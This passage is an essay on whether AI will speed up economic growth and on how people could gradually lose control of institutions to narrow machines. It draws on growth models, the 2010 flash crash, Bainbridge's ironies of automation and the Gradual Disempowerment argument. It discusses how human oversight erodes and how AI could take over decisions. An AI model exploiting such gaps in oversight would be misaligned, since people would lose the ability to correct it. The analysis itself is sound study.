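Jones and Tonetti also asked how much automation had contributed to past growth. One of their answers is that the switch from worker to machine contributed nothing in itself, because a firm makes the switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps getting better and the worker mostly would not have.

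They measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers, better-educated workers and more equipment don't explain. In their model it equals

baseline growth + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people).

For American private business since 1950, they estimated a baseline of −0.1% a year, an average capital share of 35%, and machines that improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the official figure. Nearly all of the growth therefore came from machines getting better at tasks people had already automated.

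To see how much automating more tasks contributed to productivity growth, they imagined that automation had stopped in 1950 while the existing machines kept improving. Those machines would have made a fixed set of tasks cheaper and cheaper, until almost all spending went on the tasks that people still did. Capital's share of income would have fallen nearly to zero by 2023, instead of 42%. Because so little of the economy would have benefited from better machines, 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened.

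That percentage depends heavily on the assumptions. It drops to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. If tasks were automated at only half the estimated rate, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no percentage for that case.

Jones and Tonetti got the estimated rate from ChatGPT. They had its Deep Research mode list at least 100 essential tasks for an industry and estimate how automated each one was at intervals of about a decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. There are no official records to check these estimates against. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called them the key "weak link" in their results, and found that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all productivity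 growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". The 87% is from the March version of the draft, in which Jones and Tonetti still warn that the numbers may change.

The broader conclusion is more reliable than the percentage. If tasks are weak links and machines improve faster than people, growth depends on giving machines new tasks, and narrow devices have probably done a great deal for prosperity. But if ChatGPT's estimates are even roughly right, the share of automated tasks more than doubled in seven decades, and a long series of narrow devices kept growth going without lastingly raising its rate, let alone making it explosive.

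### Two simulations and three endings

Growth could still speed up later, because machines also help people find new ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, a richer economy spends more on research, and research improves the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which makes the economy richer again. The simulations differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

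In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, about double the historical rate, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. Jones calls this case "Moore's Law Everywhere", and in the newer figures in his May slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

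What happens in the end depends on the last few tasks:

| The last tasks | If AI continues past patterns | If everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do them all | growth explodes, but not this century | infinite income before 2060 |
| People always do 3% of tasks | growth falls to about 0.5% a year | growth falls to about 0.5% a year |
| People's share shrinks towards zero but never gets there | growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | growth explodes |

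The 0.5% is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Once machines do every other task at almost no cost, total output can grow only as fast as the output from the tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that people may keep for several decades are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

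The 19% comes from a formula for long-run growth, Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti use 1% for n and calculate a Φ of 0.95. Small errors in Φ change the result a lot. At 0.90 the formula gives 9% a year, at 0.99 it gives 99%, and above 1 growth explodes. For the computer industry, Φ is about 2.

In the slower simulation, the paths to the three endings look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which ending was coming. Steady growth of 2% or 2.5% is about as likely before an explosion as before stagnation, and so is the arrival of another automated device, unless the device does one of the tasks that would otherwise have been among the last to be automated.

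Jones concludes in the essay version of his talk that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up much. Computers can invert matrices (a basic calculation with tables of numbers) quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's summary of the essay, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), stresses that Jones fully expects AI's abilities to keep growing fast but doesn't think this will quickly lead to rapid growth in everything else. Jones's example is the driverless car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a famous race for such cars in 2005.

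### Whether the past is a fair guide

The critics mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that AI will behave like earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to the January draft, in which output by 2040 was only 4% higher than without the acceleration. He objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist could have written it ten years ago.

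In the model, new ideas make machines better at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey instead expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks, since anyone who removed one would make a fortune. But builders and hospitals have had this incentive to automate their most expensive work for decades, so the historical figures should already include much of its effect. A break with past trends would require AI to make the bottlenecks easier to remove, which depends on AI's abilities rather than on incentives.

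Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems whose number grows with investment. The number of people grows slowly, so digital workers could relieve the shortage of workers that limits growth. But in the model, machines already fully replace people at any task they can do, so digital workers change the result only if they can do tasks that other machines can't, or if companies can multiply them much faster than ordinary equipment. If they can write software but can't rewire a house, the wiring remains a weak link.

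Coey's strongest objection is that AI may change how research works. Jones and Tonetti use an estimate from earlier studies of how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. AI could change this number by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, and such a change could not be predicted from past data. Coey admits that he is suggesting extensions rather than building a better model, so his objections don't produce a different growth rate.

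A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and AI to be more productive than people by then at any of the jobs that growth requires and that Jones considers hard to automate. If that happens, σ would no longer make human labour a limit on growth, because people would no longer be the weak links. Other limits, such as energy, would remain.

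The blogger's evidence is mostly about cognitive work, such as a well-known graph from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. The blogger believes that the pattern extends to physical work and that robots now mainly need more computing, more data and ordinary hardware engineering. Robots that learn dexterous movements give this some support, but driving was slow to automate even though cars had good hardware from the start.

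This disagreement is about generality. The blogger thinks AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems that learn a single task gave way to systems whose learning transfers to other tasks. In the blogger's view, the economic data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show this change. A general worker would take over the remaining tasks together, while narrow machines take them over one at a time and leave the hardest for last. On either view, one more narrow device adds a little to output and does not start explosive growth.

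### The task of improving AI

Automating AI research may be an exception, because it would produce better AI, which could set off Good's intelligence explosion.

Drexler argued in 2019 that automating AI research is the most direct route to explosive growth. Engineers can automate research tasks one by one, and no machine has to rewrite itself, because the programs that do the research can be different from the ones they improve. A narrow tool for testing designs could therefore help produce general systems even if it never became part of one.

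The computer scientist Nick Szabo has pointed out that computers have been improving computers since the first compiler. A compiler translates code that programmers can read into instructions that a processor can run. In 1962, programmers at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp itself and had it compile its own code. Chip designers also rely on computers to arrange billions of transistors. This has gone on for decades without explosive growth because people still had to supply new ideas. A compiler that compiles itself into a faster program will run faster the next time, but compiling it again won't speed it up further.

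AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, comes closer to supplying the ideas. In May 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important operation in the training of Gemini 23% faster. The system runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the training of its own successors.

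The faster operation cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. If it now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it must have taken about 5% of the training time before. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. The rest of the training is a weak link, like the waiters in the restaurant.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises a program to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot quickly picks the low-hanging fruit. If it can't reach any higher, the harvest speeds up for a while and then depends on people with ladders again. An early burst of improvements is therefore poor evidence of how long they will continue.

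### How much research AI now does

The most detailed published account of AI doing its developer's work is *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which develops Claude. It describes how Anthropic's staff wrote all their own code at first, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that account, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the agent Claude Code appeared. The amount of code per person has risen eightfold.

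Eight times as much code speeds up research by less than a factor of eight, because experiments also take time. Suppose a project takes ten days, four to write the code and six to run experiments on the available chips. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the project takes 6.5 days, and the research speeds up by a factor of about 1.5. Instant coding would raise that only to 1.7. These proportions are invented, but experiments do use a lot of computing. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products.

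### Whether the feedback is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), examines whether AI's help with AI research could keep progress accelerating even if developers hired nobody and bought no more chips. They call such acceleration self-sustaining. An intelligence explosion, which they define as abilities that become infinite in finite time, is a stronger condition.

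Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which is high when developers need little computing to reach a given level of ability. The computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of about 700 since then. Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways:

- directly, because earlier discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find;
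- through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with the research.

The size of each effect is the percentage by which the pace of improvement changes when efficiency rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two percentages add up to more than 1%.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and the effect through AI is 0.3, for a total of 0.8. When efficiency doubles, improvements arrive 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast. They would have to arrive twice as fast to keep efficiency's growth rate constant, so the growth rate falls by 13%. If the effect through AI were 0.6, the total would be 1.1, improvements would arrive 2.14 times as fast, and the growth rate would rise by 7%. A feedback loop can therefore exist, and even get stronger, while growth still slows.

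This is also why automating all AI research might not cause an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if the work has to wait for chips or data.

To compare the model with reality, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive with 9% gains, compared with 4 times with 15% gains.

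On these figures the feedback is too weak, but it has been getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will soon be strong enough. The figures are also rough. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year, and no public data show how much computing power companies use to run AI models for research. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors on an earlier version, calls the calculation "very loose" and meant as a first draft, and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

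Money provides another feedback loop. A company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips to train an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is already obvious, and it does not require the whole economy to grow faster. They left it out of the main calculation, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

An acceleration could also remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help AI research from the broader ones that produce most economic value. A model might become much better at shortening training runs, where a program can measure every improvement, without getting much better at negotiating a contract or caring for a patient. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster with little effect on the economy. The effect would spread only if more efficient algorithms also kept improving the broader abilities,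 and developers might lack the data for that, because they have millions of programs to train models on but very few records of how a good nurse handles a difficult night.

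## Losing control to machines that are not generally intelligent

### Replacing the tellers first

Explosive growth would probably require machines to do almost every essential task, but people could lose control of their institutions to machines that do much less. J. Storrs Hall, whose definition of the singularity includes control, described how this might happen in *ESP*, a Foresight Institute blog post. He regarded a company or a government as a program that runs on people, because they follow its rules. Hall thought the American income tax form, which taxpayers work through as a processor runs a program, could just as well have been written in the programming language COBOL.

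According to Hall, computers are now replacing the people these programs run on. The change starts at the bottom, so "the tellers are replaced first, the bank presidents last". A machine takes over a job as soon as it can do it as well as a person, or just "well enough". At first people notice only that services work slightly better. Some people may keep their titles indefinitely as figureheads who believe they are in charge.

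A president who can reverse a decision and make the reversal stick is probably not a figurehead. Checking this works better than asking, since a figurehead and a president with real power would give the same answers. Someone who can stop a bank from lending to casinos by noon controls that decision, even if programs approve every loan, but someone who can't find out which program to change doesn't control it.

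Hall's post claims that the handover is gradual, that it ends with machines making the decisions that matter, and that this is the singularity. History mostly supports the first claim, although his own example is less simple than it looks. The economist James Bessen found that the number of bank tellers in the United States kept rising for decades after cash machines arrived. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time advising customers.

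Machines that gradually take over decisions may never reach the important ones. A teller mostly follows rules, while a president chooses between conflicting goals and changes the rules, so automation could stop somewhere between the two. Hall, however, wrote in The Futurist that companies already relied on algorithms no manager understood, and that it was "a very short step" to a system whose decisions earned more than the managers' did. This is plausible for setting prices, where results come in daily, but less so for deciding whether to enter a new country.

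Comparing a teller to a program also overlooks her judgment. She can see that a rule makes no sense for the customer in front of her, and can ask a manager or refuse to apply it. A cash machine can't do this, so replacing tellers with machines transfers some control as well as work. An institution can lose many small checks on its rules long before a machine makes any decisions at board level.

Hall says that what matters about the singularity is "smarter-than-human AIs" making the important decisions. But the mechanism he describes requires only machines that work well enough, and mediocre software could take over most of a bank this way.

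### Machines that act before anyone can stop them

Decades earlier, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had explained why control doesn't depend on superior intelligence. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that machines could outperform people at a task without being more intelligent, by being faster and more precise. People might not understand what a machine was doing until it had finished. They could in principle still criticise or correct it, but too late to make any difference.

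His argument amounts to a condition for keeping control:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done.

A driver who needs a second to reach the brake can't control a car that must start braking within 0.4 seconds. People can also lose control of a slow machine if information about it reaches them even more slowly. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped making bottles. He compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he can't sense his body's position. An off switch is little use if, as Wiener put it, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

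The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented example. American share indices had already lost more than 4% that day. In the afternoon they fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

Investigators traced much of the fall to one program. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators, puts their value at over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. At that rate, selling all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes would require the whole market to trade about 833,000, or 42,000 a minute.

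The rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the buying came from other fast programs that resold the contracts almost immediately, often to each other. This raised the volume, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that the selling program responded by selling more. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but added only about 200 to their holdings.

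An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a cent a share.

None of the programs involved was close to generally intelligent, and the selling program didn't even take the price into account. The crash was over within an hour, but the regulators didn't publish their full findings until almost five months later, much as Wiener would have expected. Their explanation was still incomplete. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

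The five-second halt shows that a fast, simple device can also help people regain control. It worked because engineers had foreseen that prices might collapse too quickly for anyone to react.

### Supervisors who are out of practice

Supervisors can also lose control when they have time to act but no longer know how. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Hardly anyone can pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators' skills also fade without practice, yet taking over requires more skill than usual because automatic systems tend to fail in unusual conditions.

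Bainbridge noticed that the first supervisors of an automated plant had usually learned the work by doing it by hand, and that their successors would not have done so. If a tenth of the people with manual experience retire each year and nobody replaces them, 35% are left after ten years and 12% after twenty. The plant may run perfectly throughout, so its managers get no warning that the skill is disappearing.

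The loss of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 fits her description. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and they did not recover from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

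Skills can also fade within months. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics whose doctors had started using an AI program that does nothing but point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the program, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

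Practice in simulators helps operators, as it does pilots. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at real failures. But a manager whose system has not failed in ten years will find that spending hard to justify.

### Competitors who stop checking

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI eventually to make faster and better decisions than people about investments, suppliers and resources. Companies that insist on close human oversight would then be at a competitive disadvantage, and some might go out of business.

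Suppose two companies sell the same product for 100. The first pays staff to check its programs' decisions, so each unit costs it 97, compared with 93 for the second, which doesn't check. If the second company cuts its price to 96, it still earns 3 on each sale. The first would lose 1 on each sale at that price, so it has to stop checking, find savings elsewhere or lose its customers.

If unchecked decisions lead to mistakes that cost the careless company 5 per sale, its total costs rise to 98 and the advantage shifts to the careful company. But if the mistakes harm other people instead, such as applicants whom a lender wrongly refuses, the careless company keeps its lead. Competition therefore discourages oversight mainly where a company would spend more on checking than it would lose from the mistakes that checking prevents.

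A law that requires every company to make the same checks can remove this pressure, because no company can then gain an advantage by skipping them. The pressure is harder to remove between countries, because no authority can impose the same rule on rival armies. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand over military and economic decisions for fear of falling behind.

### From many small handovers to disempowerment

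Competition is only one part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They want to show that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI trying to seize power. The argument has six steps:

1. The economy, states and culture currently serve people's interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because these systems need human work and thought.
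3. As machines do more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, machines may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread between systems, for example when a company uses its wealth to lobby for rules that make it wealthier.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

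The second step is the most original. A government that wants to stay in power needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. So even a dictator has to keep a fair number of people on his side. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can listen to their citizens less.

Obvious remedies might backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now rely on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

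*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies routes to AI disasters and similarly describes gradual loss of control as a process with many participants and no single defining event. This makes it hard to decide when to raise the alarm.

Parts of this argument require machines that can replace people in nearly every role, which would make them an AGI or a collection of systems equivalent to one. Other parts require much less:

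| Source of people's influence | What would weaken it | Does this require machines that can do nearly everything? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and the spending they pay for | an economy that hardly needs human work | yes |
| Taxes on people's incomes | a large source of revenue that needs few workers | no, since oil can have the same effect |
| Soldiers and police who may refuse orders | automatic weapons and surveillance | no, only machines for those jobs |
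| Voters and officials who understand decisions | rules and programs too fast or complicated to follow | no |
| People as the makers and audience of culture | AI that produces, selects and consumes most of it | yes for complete replacement, no for a strong influence |

Wages are the clearest case. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that machines took over most of workers' remaining tasks between 1950 and 2023, yet labour's share barely changed, as one would expect if the tasks workers kept were weak links. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

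Narrow automation can thus take over many tasks without removing the influence people get from being needed in the economy. This also means that wages would be a poor warning of losing that influence, because they could stay stable until machines were close to doing the last few tasks.

Owning the machines might not protect people who can no longer earn wages. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that the aristocracy had capital and political control at the start of the industrial revolution, yet failed to maintain its relative power. The comparison is limited because the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many of their families stayed rich. In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a more extreme case in which automated companies keep mining, building and expanding for no human purpose. Such an economy would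 need machines for every job in it, including unforeseen repairs, which is well beyond what narrow systems can do.

The main sociological objection is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse and that society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a technology to an open door, which people can decline to walk through.

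Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance could therefore fail, though this doesn't show that it will. Strikes, elections and lawsuits have often changed how a technology spread. They work best while employers and governments still need the people who organise them, and that need depends on how many roles machines can fill.

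### Whether people will stay in charge

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, expect people and organisations to keep control of AI. The critical post *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their view that controlling AI will become a growing share of people's work. They expect companies to find badly controlled AI too unreliable to be profitable, and they want regulation to strengthen the incentive to control it. Their methods of control include audits, limits on what a system may access, and automatic cut-outs like the one that halted the flash crash.

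Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a more capable system must gain power over people, because people also become more capable by using it. A crane lifts far more than its operator can, but the operator still controls it.

One worry is that supervising machines that do mental work may differ from supervising machines that do physical work. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* points out that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what they will do when machines take over mental work too. Bainbridge's argument makes the question harder, because someone who has never done a job is poorly placed to supervise it.

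The number of systems per supervisor also matters. Suppose one person supervises 100 programs, and each needs half a minute of help an hour. That 50 minutes of work seems manageable, but if a shared fault stops 20 programs at once, the last waits nearly ten minutes for attention. Shared faults are likely when a company runs many copies of the same model, so the average workload is a poor guide to how much control a supervisor has in an emergency.

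Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 on its programming agent, Claude Code, give some direct evidence of how people supervise AI agents. New users let the agent work without their approval of each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Within a few months, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

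These users were moving from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will keep supervising, but this kind of supervision depends on noticing problems in time, as Wiener warned. The figures describe one company's product, used mostly for programming, where people can usually undo a mistake, so they don't show how much authority a hospital or an army would give an agent.

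### Why an office is not quite a program

Hall's argument assumes that institutions mostly execute rules. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give a different account of what officials do. They count markets, bureaucracies and democracies as social technologies, which let large numbers of people act together by simplifying a complicated world. Prices, census categories and the outputs of AI models all leave out most of what they describe. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as a new social technology that will alter the older ones without simply replacing them.

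Their example of what simplification can do is the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators could then mix in just enough good wheat to lift a poor batch into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical. A crude classification had moved power from farmers to elevator owners without any computer.

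Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can replace officials wholesale, because officials often have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. In the 1930s, America's Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. A program can maximise a number once somebody has decided how much each goal counts, but that decision is political. A good official may also revise her understanding of a policy's purpose when an odd case comes up, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with unjustified confidence.

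This objection works well against the claim that machines could run an institution as well as people do, but less well against the claim that they will end up running it. Hall expected handovers to machines that were merely good enough, and an organisation may accept worse decisions on rare cases to save money on common ones. If so, people with unusual problems would lose influence first.

Farrell and Shalizi do not think that AI will simply give leaders more power, either. Chinese officials already manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them, and could learn to manipulate the documents that an AI system summarises. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using language models will be less controllable than either critics or enthusiasts expect. Everyone involved could then lose control without it passing to a machine.

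### Testing the handover against three marks of a singularity

Handing control to narrow machines can bring unpredictability and, in some cases, irreversible change. It can't bring intelligence above the human level in the sense that Good, Vinge and Hall intended, because a thousand programs that each excel at one task still leave everything else to people. If a whole institution counts as more intelligent than any of its members, then markets and governments passed the human level long before computers, and automating them would not be what brought about the singularity. Farrell and Shalizi, who cite the economist Brad DeLong's description of humanity as an "anthology intelligence" that uses knowledge no single person has, date the singularity to the Industrial Revolution.

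A machine can be unpredictable with very little intelligence. Wiener described draughts programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat their programmers using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. The flash crash surprised nearly everyone, but investigators could eventually explain much of what the trading programs had done. Vinge had a different kind of unpredictability in mind, because he expected people to be unable to follow minds far beyond their own.

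Expectations about machines can also disrupt society on their own. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the belief that a technological singularity is approaching. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Panic about AGI could similarly upset politics or employment even if nobody ever built it.

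Whether a loss of control can be undone depends on what the machines control. Wiener worried about a program that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning didn't match what a country wanted, the program might win by those rules and still destroy the country. It would need no other abilities, and nobody could undo the result. Jones adds that weak links may speed up the dangers of AI, because breaking one can stop everything that depends on it. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system.

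The gradual handover is usually easier to reverse, though this gets harder with time. A country where nobody remembered how to run the electricity grid by hand could train new operators, provided it had kept the manual switches and could tolerate some years of worse service. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence they fear "effectively irreversible" because people would no longer have the wealth, votes or labour with which to demand a reversal. Narrow machines could take away some of that bargaining power, especially if they replaced soldiers and police. But as long as a society needed most people's work, those people could threaten to stop working.
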